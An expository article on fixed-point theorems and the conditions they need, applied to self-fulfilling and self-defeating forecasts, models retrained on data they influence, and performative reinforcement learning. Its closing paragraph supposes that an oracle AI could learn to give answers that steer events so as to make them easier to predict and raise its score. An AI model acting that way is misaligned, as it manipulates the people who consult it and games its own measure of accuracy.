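# Fixed points in AI alignment arguments and the continuity they assume

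## What a fixed point is and what guarantees one

A fixed point of a mathematical map is an input that the map returns unchanged. Among the real numbers, squaring has two fixed points, 0 and 1, while adding one has none. Fixed points matter to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their designers intend, because many arguments in the field describe a loop and assume that it settles. When a company repeatedly retrains a model on data that the model's deployment has changed, a fixed point is a model that the next round of training leaves unchanged. When a forecasting system publishes a probability and people react to it, a fixed point is a forecast that is still true after everyone has read it. When two systems train against each other, a fixed point is a pair of strategies where neither system can gain by changing only its own, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.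 Several theorems guarantee that fixed points exist, but only under conditions, usually continuity and convexity. Authors often leave these conditions unstated, and some ordinary systems violate them.

### A forecast that cannot come true

Suppose a health agency must publish, each autumn, the probability p that a city's hospitals will run out of beds in winter. The city acts only if the published figure is above one half. When p is at most 0.5, nobody postpones operations or hires extra nurses, and the chance of a shortage is 0.8. When p is above 0.5, the city does both, and the chance falls to 0.2. Write R(p) for the probability that results from publishing p:

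R(p) = 0.8 when p ≤ 0.5

R(p) = 0.2 when p > 0.5

The agency wants a forecast with R(p) = p, but none exists, even though the agency knows exactly how the city will respond. R takes only the values 0.8 and 0.2, so only those forecasts could come true, but publishing either one produces the other. Every forecast is off by at least 0.3, since the error is 0.8 − p below the threshold and p − 0.2 above it. If the agency tried to correct itself each year by publishing the previous year's true probability, its forecasts would alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

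R is an example of a response map, the rule that takes a forecast (or, in other settings, a model or a policy) to what results from it. Here the response is self-defeating, since a higher forecast makes the event less likely, but a true forecast can still exist. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of predictions that influence their own targets, gives an argument that goes back to Herbert Simon's work on election forecasts in the 1950s. The argument can be drawn in a square with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, so that the two are equal on the diagonal. The outcome of forecasting 0 is a point on the left edge, and the outcome of forecasting 1 is a point on the right edge. Any unbroken line within the square that joins these points must touch the diagonal, and wherever it does, the forecast comes true.

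Let g(p) = R(p) − p, which is zero exactly when p is a fixed point. Since every outcome is between 0 and 1, g(0) is at least zero and g(1) is at most zero, so if g is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere from 0 to 1. In the hospital example, g falls from 0.8 to 0.3 as p rises from 0 to 0.5, then jumps to −0.3 without passing through zero.

A map f is continuous at x if keeping the input close enough to x keeps the output as close as one likes to f(x). Formally, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that inputs within δ of x have outputs within ε of f(x). The hospital map is discontinuous at 0.5, because an arbitrarily small change in the forecast there moves the outcome by 0.6. A continuous response crosses the diagonal however steep it is, even if it falls from 0.8 to 0.2 within a thousandth of a percentage point.

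### Brouwer's theorem and its conditions

The pencil argument works for a single number. A model has millions or billions of parameters, and a policy assigns probabilities to many actions, so the arguments about AI need a version for many dimensions. The standard one is the theorem of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which Brouwer (1912), in *Über Abbildung von Mannigfaltigkeiten*, published in the *Mathematische Annalen*. It concerns a set K of points in n-dimensional space:

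If K is non-empty, compact and convex, and f: K → K is continuous, then f(x) = x for some x in K.

In finitely many dimensions, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded. A bounded set fits inside some large ball, and a closed set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, so the line segment between any two of them stays inside the set. The notation f: K → K means that every output of f lies in K, the set of allowed inputs. If any one of the conditions is dropped, there are simple maps with no fixed point.

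| Set | Map | Missing condition |
|---|---|---|
| A circle (the rim only) | Rotate by a quarter turn | Convexity |
| The two points 0 and 1 | Swap them | Convexity |
| The whole real line | x ↦ x + 1 | Boundedness |
| The numbers strictly between 0 and 1 | x ↦ (x + 1)/2 | Closedness |
| The interval from 0 to 1, ends included | The hospital forecast | Continuity |

Filling in the missing points repairs both failures of convexity. Filling in the circle makes a disc, and the rotation fixes its centre. Filling the gap between 0 and 1 lets the swap extend to x ↦ 1 − x, which fixes ½. The theorem needs slightly less than convexity, since it also holds for a crescent that can be bent reversibly into a disc, but a set with a hole or a gap will not do. Whether the added points mean anything depends on the application. If 0 and 1 stand for two models that a company might deploy, then ½ is a solution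 only if the company can deploy "half of each".

The swap is continuous but has no fixed point. Its two points are isolated, so no two different inputs are close together and every map on the set is continuous. The same is true of any finite list of candidate models. When an argument involves choosing from a finite list, appealing to the smoothness of the world's response addresses one condition for a fixed point but leaves another unaddressed.

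### Ties, contractions and order

Brouwer's theorem takes each input to a single output. Many response maps are not like that: two strategies may be equally good replies to an opponent, and two models may fit the same data equally well. Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, extended the result to maps φ that take each point to a set of points. In symbols:

If K is non-empty, compact and convex, and φ is an upper hemicontinuous map that sends each x in K to a non-empty, closed, convex subset of K, then x ∈ φ(x) for some x in K.

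Upper hemicontinuity (Kakutani wrote "upper semi-continuous") requires that if inputs xₙ approach x, and permitted outputs yₙ ∈ φ(xₙ) approach y, then y is a permitted output at x. A fixed point here is an input that is among its own permitted outputs, such as a strategy that is one of the best replies to itself.

Kakutani's proof shows why each φ(x) must be convex. Kakutani cuts K into small cells, picks one permitted output at each corner and interpolates linearly between the corners. This gives an ordinary continuous map, which has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Repeating this with finer and finer cells gives a sequence of fixed points, with a subsequence that converges to a point x₀. Upper hemicontinuity ensures that the outputs at the surrounding corners tend to members of φ(x₀), and x₀ is a weighted average of these members. Convexity is needed to guarantee that this average is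 also in φ(x₀), which makes x₀ a fixed point of φ.

Applying the same construction to the hospital forecast requires allowing both responses at the threshold, so that φ(0.5) = {0.2, 0.8} and the limit condition holds. The interpolated maps cross the diagonal at points that approach 0.5, which is an average of 0.2 and 0.8 but not a member of the pair. If the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.8 replaces the pair, Kakutani's theorem applies and 0.5 is the fixed point, but only of the enlarged map. A real city that does nothing on reading "0.5" still has a shortage with probability 0.8, so the forecast is still wrong. Anyone who fills in a jump to make a theorem apply should therefore explain what the added values represent.

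Stefan Banach's theorem of 1922 replaces compactness and convexity by a stronger demand on the map. Suppose f is a contraction, so that for some fixed factor q < 1,

d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ q · d(x, y) for all x and y,

where d is distance. If the space is non-empty and complete, meaning that every sequence whose members bunch ever closer together has a limit in the space, then f has exactly one fixed point x*. Repeated application of f reaches it from any starting point, at least in the limit, and after k steps the remaining distance is at most qᵏ times the original one. Uniqueness takes one line: two fixed points at distance d would satisfy d ≤ qd, which forces d = 0.

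A city with a milder response illustrates this. Let the response be R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, which is still self-defeating but gradual, with q = 0.5. If an agency starts with a forecast of 0.8 and each year publishes the probability that its last forecast produced, its next forecasts will be 0.2, 0.5, 0.35, 0.425 and 0.3875, each half as far from the true forecast of 0.4 as the one before. This strong guarantee requires a strong assumption. Every contraction is continuous, and even x + 1 doesn't qualify, because it preserves distances exactly instead of shrinking them.

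The fourth theorem needs no continuity at all. Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, works with order in place of distance. A complete lattice is a partially ordered set in which every collection of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound; the interval from 0 to 1 is one, and so is the set of lists of n such numbers, compared entry by entry. The theorem reads:

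If L is a complete lattice and f: L → L preserves order, so that x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y), then f has a least fixed point and a greatest fixed point.

To prove this, let u be the least upper bound of all x with x ≤ f(x). For each such x we have x ≤ u, so x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u). Hence f(u) is also an upper bound of the collection, and u ≤ f(u). Applying f to both sides gives f(u) ≤ f(f(u)), so f(u) belongs to the collection and cannot exceed u. Therefore f(u) = u.

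A forecast of a bank run has the opposite effect from the hospital forecast. It is self-fulfilling, because fear of a run makes one more likely. For example, R(p) might be 0.2 when p ≤ 0.5 and 0.8 when p > 0.5. This map jumps by the same amount and at the same point as the hospital map, but forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 both come true. Tarski's theorem applies here because a higher forecast never makes the event less likely. The theorem does not apply to the hospital map, which reverses order: 0.4 is less than 0.6, but R(0.4) is more than R(0.6).

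Tarski also shows that a map of an interval into itself has a fixed point if all its jumps are upward, even if it decreases between them. The map's graph starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it can avoid meeting the diagonal only by jumping down past it. Continuous maps and order-preserving maps are both special cases. For a single public forecast, the discontinuity that can rule out a fixed point is a threshold at which a higher forecast suddenly makes the event much less likely, as one would expect when a warning triggers precautions.

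Tarski notes that the extension does not hold for general lattices. With several linked forecasts, the order-based argument requires that raising any one forecast never lowers any outcome, and a single self-defeating forecast violates this condition.

### Five separate claims

A sentence such as "training will settle at an equilibrium" can contain five claims: that a fixed point exists, that there is only one, that the process reaches it, that computing it is feasible, and that it is good. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which set up the theory of models that shift their own data, treats most of these separately. It examines when stable models exist, how to find them efficiently, when retraining converges, and when stable models also predict well. Many looser arguments prove existence and then assume the rest.

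The bank example has more than one fixed point, and smooth responses can too. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks a forecasting system how likely her startup is to succeed, with investors reading the answer. In his worked version, the response is continuous and increasing, and three forecasts would come true if announced, namely 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Repeatedly replacing the forecast with the resulting probability of success shrinks small errors near 0.1 and 0.9, where the slope of the response is about 0.49 and 0.79 respectively, but enlarges them near 0.8, where the slope is about 1.17. A forecaster who starts at 0.4 and follows this process ends up at 0.1, while one who starts at 0.85 ends up at 0.9. Because all three forecasts are accurate, something other than accuracy has to select one.

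Applying a function repeatedly may not lead to its fixed point, even when there is only one. The response R(p) = 1 − p is continuous and its only fixed point is 0.5, but an agency that first publishes 0.8 and then follows the outcomes will alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. An increasing function can also fail to converge to its fixed point if it has jumps. Let f(x) = (x + 0.5)/2 for x below 0.5 and f(x) = 0.75 for x at or above 0.5. This function is increasing and its only fixed point is 0.75, but the sequence starting at 0 runs 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and approaches 0.5 without ever reaching it. In Heitzig's construction, too, the iteration may have to continue beyond infinitely many steps before it stabilises if there is no continuity.

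Game theorists have worked longest on the gap between proving that a fixed point exists and finding a way to reach it. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) notes that Nash's proof begins by defining a rule for adjusting strategies, and that this rule is known to cycle. The equilibrium concept is often defended on the grounds that players will eventually get there, but after seven decades nobody has found an adjustment rule that is fast to compute at each step and converges to an equilibrium in every game from every start. Some rules always converge, such as "move in a straight line towards equilibrium z", but to follow that one the players must already know z. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no rule with quick steps can always converge unless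 a widely believed separation in complexity theory fails. The conjecture, which remains open, covers even rules allowed exponentially many steps.

The class of problems called PPAD helps describe how hard it is to compute the fixed points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) defines PPAD as the class of search problems that reduce efficiently to finding an exact fixed point of a piecewise linear map from the n-dimensional cube to itself. Such a map always has a fixed point, but no known general method finds one in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Without the restriction to piecewise linear maps, there are continuous maps of the square into itself that a program can compute to any desired accuracy, but whose fixed points no program can compute to any desired accuracy.

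In retraining, the change from easy to hard is abrupt when the task is to find a stable model. For a standard class of models, a number ρ bounds the factor by which one round of retraining can stretch the distance between two models. When ρ is below 1, Banach's theorem applies and retraining converges, though the number of rounds grows roughly as 1/(1 − ρ). *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a model that is stable to within a small tolerance ε is as hard as any problem in PPAD, even when ρ exceeds 1 by only a constant multiple of ε. This holds even for a quadratic loss and a data distribution that shifts linearly with the model. Stable models still exist in these instances, since the response is continuous on a compact convex set. If ρ exceeds 1 by only an amount of order ε⁴, a fast algorithm exists.

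Fixed points of order-preserving maps can also be hard to find. On a single scale, repeated halving works quickly. Each step tests the midpoint m and keeps the upper half if f(m) ≥ m and the lower half otherwise, so a scale of a million points takes about twenty tests. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) shows that, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem in many dimensions, even when the algorithm can inspect the full description of the map and the map is guaranteed to preserve order. Like the PPAD results, this one concerns worst cases, and a particular training process may well be easier. But someone who relies on that needs a reason specific to the process, because the existence theorem does not supply one.

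The theorems have no bearing on whether a fixed point is desirable. In the bank example, forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 are both exactly right. A forecaster paid by squared error has the same expected penalty, 0.16, for either one, but the depositors will care which is issued.

A fixed point need not be the best available model, even when judged only by predictive accuracy. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on a feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and on the model's own parameter θ. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε now measures how strongly the prediction influences the coin. The only stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the model with the smallest squared error on the data it brings about has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = ε = 0.2 and X = +1, the stable model predicts 0.75, which is the true probability. The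 optimal model predicts about 0.83, when the true probability is about 0.77. Its expected loss is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

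## Models retrained on data they have influenced

A bank that expects a loan applicant to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts change which roads drivers take, and crime forecasts change where police patrol. Anyone who later retrains such a model fits it to data that the old model helped produce. Perdomo and colleagues call these predictions performative, and they describe the retraining loop precisely enough to ask when it has a fixed point.

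The framework rests on a distribution map D. If a company deploys the model with parameters θ, then D(θ) is the probability distribution of the data that results. The map itself never changes, so deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution. Let ℓ(z; φ) be the loss of model φ on the data point z. The loss of φ on the data that θ produces is then

DPR(θ, φ) = the average of ℓ(Z; φ) over data Z drawn from D(θ),

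where DPR stands for "decoupled performative risk". Retraining takes θ to a model G(θ), the φ with the smallest DPR(θ, φ). A model is performatively stable if it is a fixed point of G, so that no other model does better on the data it produces. A model is performatively optimal if it minimises PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ), the loss that each model incurs on its own data.

Stable and optimal models correspond to two kinds of equilibrium in game theory. Suppose the company chooses a model θ and the population, as a second player, responds with the data D(θ). A stable model and its data form a Nash equilibrium, in which the company takes the data as given, because the model is the best response to the data and the data are the population's response to the model. An optimal model is the company's choice in a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which it commits first and anticipates how the population will respond.

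Perdomo and colleagues prove one theorem about the existence of stable models and another about convergence to them, with quite different requirements.

| | A stable model exists | Retraining converges to the only stable model |
|---|---|---|
| Response of the data | Continuous, however strong | Sensitivity at most ε |
| Loss as a function of the parameters | Continuous and convex | Smooth (β) and strongly convex (γ) |
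| Set of models | Convex, closed and bounded | Convex and closed |
| Condition on strength | None | ρ = εβ/γ is below 1 |
| Fixed-point theorem | Kakutani | Banach |

### Why a stable model exists

Several models may fit the same data equally well, so the existence proof uses the set g(θ) of all models φ that minimise DPR(θ, φ). Let Θ be the set of available models.

1. Because Θ is closed and bounded and DPR is continuous, some model attains the minimum. Hence g(θ) is not empty.
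2. Suppose that models θₙ approach θ, and that models φₙ, each optimal on the data from θₙ, approach φ. For any rival ψ, DPR(θₙ, φₙ) ≤ DPR(θₙ, ψ). If DPR is continuous in both arguments together, the inequality still holds in the limit, so φ is optimal on the data from θ. This makes g upper hemicontinuous.
3. An average of convex functions is convex, so DPR(θ, φ) is convex in φ. The minimisers of a convex function on a convex set form a convex set, so g(θ) is convex.
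4. Kakutani's theorem now gives a θ that belongs to g(θ).

Only step 2 uses the continuity of the world's response. Perdomo and colleagues derive that step from a continuous loss and a limit on how fast D(θ) changes with θ. If data points can be arbitrarily large, the derivation also needs a limit on how fast the loss grows with their size.

In their simplest counterexample, only this step fails. The model is a single number θ from 0 to 1 that predicts an outcome Y, with loss (Y − θ)². The outcome is certain to be 1 if θ is at most ½, and certain to be 0 otherwise. (The original puts θ = ½ in the other case, which makes no difference here.) The best prediction is the outcome itself, so G(θ) = 1 when θ ≤ ½ and G(θ) = 0 when θ > ½. Starting from 0, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. No stable model exists, because only 0 and 1 could be stable and each leads to the other. This happens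 even though the loss is smooth and strongly convex in θ and the set of models is compact and convex.

An optimal model does exist in this example. The performative risk is (1 − θ)² for θ up to ½ and θ² beyond it, with a minimum of ¼ at θ = ½. A company that deployed this model would see the outcome 1 every time. The next routine retraining would replace the model with θ = 1, so the company would have to stop retraining to keep the optimal one.

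Perdomo and colleagues write that optimal models always exist, but this also requires some continuity. If we move the threshold to 0.6 and let θ = 0.6 itself produce the outcome 0, the risk approaches 0.16 as θ rises towards 0.6, but no model attains that value.

The set of models must also be bounded. If θ can be any real number and the outcome is 1 + θ, retraining maps θ to 1 + θ, so there is no fixed point.

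### Why retraining converges

The convergence theorem assumes bounds set by three numbers instead of continuity. The sensitivity ε limits how much the data change with the model. If two models are a distance r apart, their data distributions are at most εr apart in earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as either the model or the data point changes. The strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters change.

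Retraining on the data from two models θ and θ′ produces the models a = G(θ) and a′ = G(θ′). The functions F and F′ give a model's average loss on the data from θ and from θ′, respectively. The proof compares the gradients of F and F′ at a′, in the direction from a to a′.

1. The model a minimises F, and F curves upwards at a rate of at least γ. So at a′ the slope of F in this direction, multiplied by the distance ‖a − a′‖, is at least γ‖a − a′‖².
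2. The model a′ minimises F′, so the same quantity for F′ is at most zero. The two quantities therefore differ by at least γ‖a − a′‖².
3. They can differ only because the data differ. By smoothness, moving a data point by one unit changes the quantity by at most β‖a − a′‖. By sensitivity, the data move by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ on average. So the difference is at most εβ‖a − a′‖‖θ − θ′‖.
4. Combining the bounds and dividing by γ‖a − a′‖ gives ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖, with ρ = εβ/γ.

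If ρ is below 1, the retraining map G is a contraction. By Banach's theorem, there is then exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model. The proof doesn't require Θ to be bounded, because a closed set of parameter vectors is complete.

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge at all. Perdomo and colleagues consider the loss βyθ for θ between −1 and 1, where deploying θ produces the data point y = εθ. This loss is convex but not strongly convex. When θ is positive the best reply is −1, and when θ is negative it is 1, so retraining from anywhere but 0 ends up alternating between −1 and 1, no matter how small ε is. The data change smoothly with θ, but the retrained model jumps as θ crosses 0. The model θ = 0 is still stable, because its data point is 0 and every model has the same loss there, which makes every model a best reply,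 including 0 itself. Kakutani's theorem requires the best replies at 0 to include the values between −1 and 1. Here they do because of this tie, whereas in the hospital example the intermediate values would have to be added.

A company can create strong convexity by adding a penalty for moving away from a reference model. For a loss that is smooth and convex, a large enough penalty makes retraining converge whenever ε is below 1. The result is stable for the penalised loss but not for the original one. Anagnostides and colleagues caution that heavy regularisation can eliminate the equilibria that made the problem interesting.

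When the feedback is strong, retraining can also converge to a poor model. Take the coin from the previous section, whose probability of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, and set μ = 0 and ε = 0.6, with θ between −½ and ½. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.6, so θ converges to 0, where the model predicts ½ for a fair coin. The performative risk is ¼ − 0.2θ², which is highest at θ = 0, so retraining converges to the worst model available. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model and an optimal one are never more than 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data point, but this is reassuring only if ε is small.

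"Performative Prediction" also simulated a bank that scores 18,357 loan applicants with logistic regression. The credit data were real, but the applicants' response to the model was invented. Applicants could alter three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, and each applicant shifted these features by −ε times the model's weights on them. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε but not for large ε. Of the values mentioned, only the smallest, ε = 0.01, met the condition under which the paper's theorem guarantees convergence.

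The response in this simulation is continuous by construction, because applicants care about their score and incur a quadratic penalty for changing it. If the bank instead approves everyone below a cutoff, an applicant does best by changing their features just enough to pass or not changing them at all, so their best response can jump between the two. The data for the whole population may still vary smoothly if applicants differ enough, because few of them will be about to switch at any one time. Whether real populations behave this way is an empirical question.

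### Finding a stable model when feedback is strong

As noted in the previous section, finding a stable model to within a tolerance δ can be as hard as any problem in PPAD once ρ exceeds 1. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the task also belongs to PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete and equally hard as computing Nash equilibria.

The reduction is short. Let the loss be ½‖φ − z‖², and let deploying θ produce the single data point z = g(θ). The best model for that data is g(θ) itself, so retraining can imitate any continuous map from Θ to itself. Now take a map T whose fixed points are hard to find, and let

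g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ),

which takes a small step from θ towards T(θ). This g has the same fixed points as T. If T stretches distances by at most a factor K, then g stretches them by at most 1 + λ(K − 1), which is close to 1 when λ is small. But ‖g(θ) − θ‖ is also only λ times ‖T(θ) − θ‖, so a solution for g has to be more precise by the same factor to be of any use for T. That is why the border between easy and hard cases depends on the tolerance. In the table, c stands for a small constant, which differs between rows.

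| ρ | Repeated retraining | Finding a stable model to within δ |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Converges, but slowly near 1 | Time polynomial in the number of parameters and log(1/δ) |
| Exactly 1 | Can alternate forever | The same |
| Up to 1 + cδ⁴ | No guarantee | The same |
| Up to 1 + cδ | No guarantee | Time polynomial in 1/δ, by a 2025 method of Jelena Diakonikolas |
| Up to about 1 + 68δ | No guarantee | PPAD-complete, even with quadratic loss and an affine response |

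The second row shows that retraining can fail even when another method can easily find a stable model. If deploying θ produces the data point −θ, retraining flips the sign of θ forever, although 0 is stable. A better algorithm uses the direction from θ to G(θ). When ρ is at most 1, every stable model lies on the same side of θ as G(θ), so the algorithm can discard the models on the other side and test a new point among the rest.

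Above the threshold, no such shortcut works in general. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that an algorithm that learns about G only by trying models and observing what retraining returns may need a number of trials exponential in the number of parameters. In practice, each trial would mean deploying a model to the public. The proof does not rely on any unproven assumption from complexity theory.

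These are worst cases, and the maps T behind them are artificial. For ordinary strategic classification, where people alter their features at a cost to get a better decision, the complexity of finding a stable classifier is open, and Anagnostides and colleagues suspect the problem may be easier. Earlier work had shown that finding an optimal classifier is NP-hard, so aiming for one instead does not avoid the difficulty. Anagnostides and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption, it is hard to find even a classifier that no change to a single label would improve.

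### Neural networks

Both theorems assume that the loss is convex in the model's parameters, and for neural networks it isn't. A small change to the earlier example shows what this can cost. Let θ again be between −1 and 1, let deploying θ produce the data point y = εθ, and let the loss be yθ − θ². Everything is smooth, and the set of models is closed, bounded and convex. But the −θ² term puts a hill in the middle of the loss, so the best model is always at one of the ends. Deploying 1 makes −1 slightly better, deploying −1 makes 1 slightly better, and deploying 0 makes both ends equally good and 0 the worst choice. No stable model exists, however small ε is. (Deploying 1 and −1 half the time each would give a stable mixture, a distribution over models that no single model beats on the data the mixture produces.)

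Anagnostides and colleagues use a weaker notion for such cases. A model is first-order stable if, on its own data, no direction within Θ lowers the loss to first order. Such models exist under mild conditions. One proof uses the map that takes a gradient step on the current model's data and then moves to the nearest point of Θ. If the gradient varies continuously, this map is continuous, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and that point is first-order stable. When the loss is convex, the two notions of stability agree. In the hill example, the first-order stable models for small ε are the two ends and the top of the hill. Gradient descent started at 1 stays there, even though −1 has a lower loss. First-order stability may fairly describe how companies retrain networks in practice, but it is a much weaker condition than being the best fit to the model's own data.

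Another approach is to study whether the predictions converge, rather than the weights. People who respond to a credit model usually respond to its scores, and two networks with different weights can give the same scores. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) assumes that the data depend only on the prediction function. Common losses such as squared error are strongly convex in the prediction, even if they aren't convex in the weights. If the data respond weakly enough to changes in the predictions, retraining is a contraction on the space of prediction functions and converges to a unique set of predictions.

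The contraction result requires the class of prediction functions to be convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in the class is also in the class. Networks of a fixed size generally do not meet this condition. Mofakhami and colleagues omitted it from the conference proceedings version, which now carries an erratum. For non-convex classes, the corrected theorem covers squared error and needs the feedback to be about half as strong. Under these conditions, retraining ends up close to a function f* that is stable among all possible prediction functions, at a distance that depends on how well the network can approximate the functions it has to fit. The network may be unable to represent f* exactly, so the theorem does not establish that any network of the given size is stable.

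The theorem also uses a stricter measure of changes in the data, the χ² divergence, which is finite only if the two distributions allow the same data points. This excludes Perdomo and colleagues' simulated applicants, who each move to a new point whenever the weights change. The earth mover's distance would allow them, but Mofakhami and colleagues show that using it here doesn't guarantee that retraining converges. In their counterexample, a model is effectively a multiplier m between 1 and 3, and retraining replaces m with 3.75/m. Whatever the sensitivity, retraining from 1.5 alternates between 2.5 and 1.5, although √3.75 ≈ 1.94 is stable.

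They tested the approach on credit data with a small two-layer network. Rejected applicants drew new values for their easily manipulated features. The probability of rejection was the model's score plus a constant, with the score scaled so that the sum never exceeded 1. Retraining converged when the constant was 0.7 or 0.9, as the theory predicts. At 0.9, however, at least nine tenths of applicants redraw their features whatever the model does, so the model has little influence on the data. The experiment confirms the theorem for weak feedback, the case it was meant to cover.

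Mofakhami and colleagues also acknowledge that people often respond to decisions based on predictions rather than to the predictions themselves, and they leave sensitivity to decisions for future work. This matters for continuity because a small change in a prediction can reverse a decision. A bank that refuses everyone with a predicted default risk above 10% treats applicants at 9.9% and 10.1% as differently as applicants at 1% and 90%.

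### Policies that change their environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the environment consists of rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) let these rewards and probabilities depend on the deployed policy. For example, pedestrians may behave differently once they know how self-driving cars drive. A policy is stable if it is optimal in the environment it produces.

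Proving that a fixed point exists is again difficult because the set of optimal policies may not be convex, even with finitely many states and actions. Suppose an agent can enter a left or a right room, and can collect the same reward in either by acting correctly there. One optimal policy goes left and would act wrongly in the right room, which it never enters. Another goes right and would act wrongly in the left room. Averaging their action probabilities in each state gives a policy that enters each room half the time and then acts wrongly half the time, so it isn't optimal.

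Mandal and colleagues avoid this by describing a policy through its occupancy measure, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The total reward is linear in these numbers, so the optimal occupancy measures do form a convex set. If rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the occupancy measure, Kakutani's theorem shows that a stable occupancy measure exists.

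That assumption is stronger than it looks. If the agent rarely reaches some state, completely changing its behaviour there hardly alters the occupancy measure, so the assumption allows the environment to change only slightly in response. The assumption fails if pedestrians act very differently around a car depending on what it would do in a rare emergency.

*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) assumes continuity in the policy instead, and extends the existence claim to several agents. In these games a single function, the potential, tracks what each agent gains by changing only its own policy. The proof applies Kakutani's theorem to the joint policies that maximise the potential, but does not show that they form a convex set, and they may not. For example, if two agents are rewarded for choosing the same side, the potential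 is highest when both choose left or both choose right. Midway between these policies, each agent picks a side by tossing its own coin, and they match only half the time.

The conclusion can still be proved another way, using each agent's set of policies that are optimal from every state, given the other agents and the environment. These are the policies that use only best actions, so any average of them is also in the set, and Kakutani's theorem applies.

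To make retraining converge, Mandal and colleagues add a quadratic penalty on the occupancy measure. The penalty their theorem requires grows with the sensitivity of the environment, the number of states, and the fourth power of 1/(1 − discount factor), which is already 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.9. Their experiments suggest that much of this penalty is unnecessary. They used a grid world where one agent steers and others can override it. The overriding agents chose their actions by a softmax rule, which favours better actions more strongly as a sharpness parameter rises. With a penalty weight of 1, retraining converged at a sharpness of 10 but failed at 200. A softmax is continuous at any sharpness, so this failure does not show that no stable policy exists.

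All these existence results concern policies that can set the action probabilities in each state separately. A neural network policy for a large state space cannot do that. Mandal and colleagues warn that a stable policy might not exist in that case, and they leave open the conditions under which one does.

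## Oracles whose forecasts change what they forecast

Economists debated whether a published forecast could come true long before machine learning researchers did. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Morgenstern (1928) argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose*, a book on economic forecasting, that any forecast with enough authority changes what people do and so invalidates itself. Correcting the forecast for the public's reaction does not obviously help, because the corrected forecast causes a new reaction, which requires another correction, and so on without end.

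Two replies appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered prices, and Herbert Simon considered elections, where a forecast can draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Both used Brouwer's theorem to show that if the response R is continuous and bounded, some forecast P satisfies P = R(P). The endless corrections show only that one way of looking for P can fail. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani later complained that their critic Roger Buck had started from the same regress and misunderstood their theorem.

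The theorem does not identify which forecast to publish. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that solving P = R(P) requires knowing R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist without anyone ever finding it. A correct forecast may also not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed this for markets under uncertainty, where a statistically correct public forecast is guaranteed to exist only if it is based on a very narrow class of data.

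Other critics attacked the assumption of continuity. Henshel (1995) drew on social psychology to do so in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*. According to Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2026), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, the objection is that continuous reactions conflict with what we know of social life, so the theorem rarely applies. Simon returned to the subject in the same journal as Henshel in 1997. The cosmologist John Barrow wrote to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* in 1998 that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

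Barrow is right about each choice, but an election forecast concerns the total, and how accurate it can be depends on how many voters switch at the same forecast. Suppose that each of 10,000 voters deserts a candidate once her forecast share of the vote passes that voter's threshold. If the thresholds all differ, her share falls in steps of 0.0001, and some forecast is accurate to within that amount. If most voters desert her when the forecast passes 50%, her share can collapse at that point, and every forecast may be badly wrong. Palacio-Vera's model spreads people's thresholds along a bell curve, and he lists the absence of threshold effects among the assumptions his results depend on.

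### An AI that only answers questions

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that answers questions or makes forecasts but does not act on goals of its own. Some researchers hope that oracles would be useful and safer than autonomous agents. But people consult an oracle to decide what to do, so its answers affect the events they describe. An oracle that learns to exploit this could raise its score by giving answers that make the world easier to predict, which might harm people.

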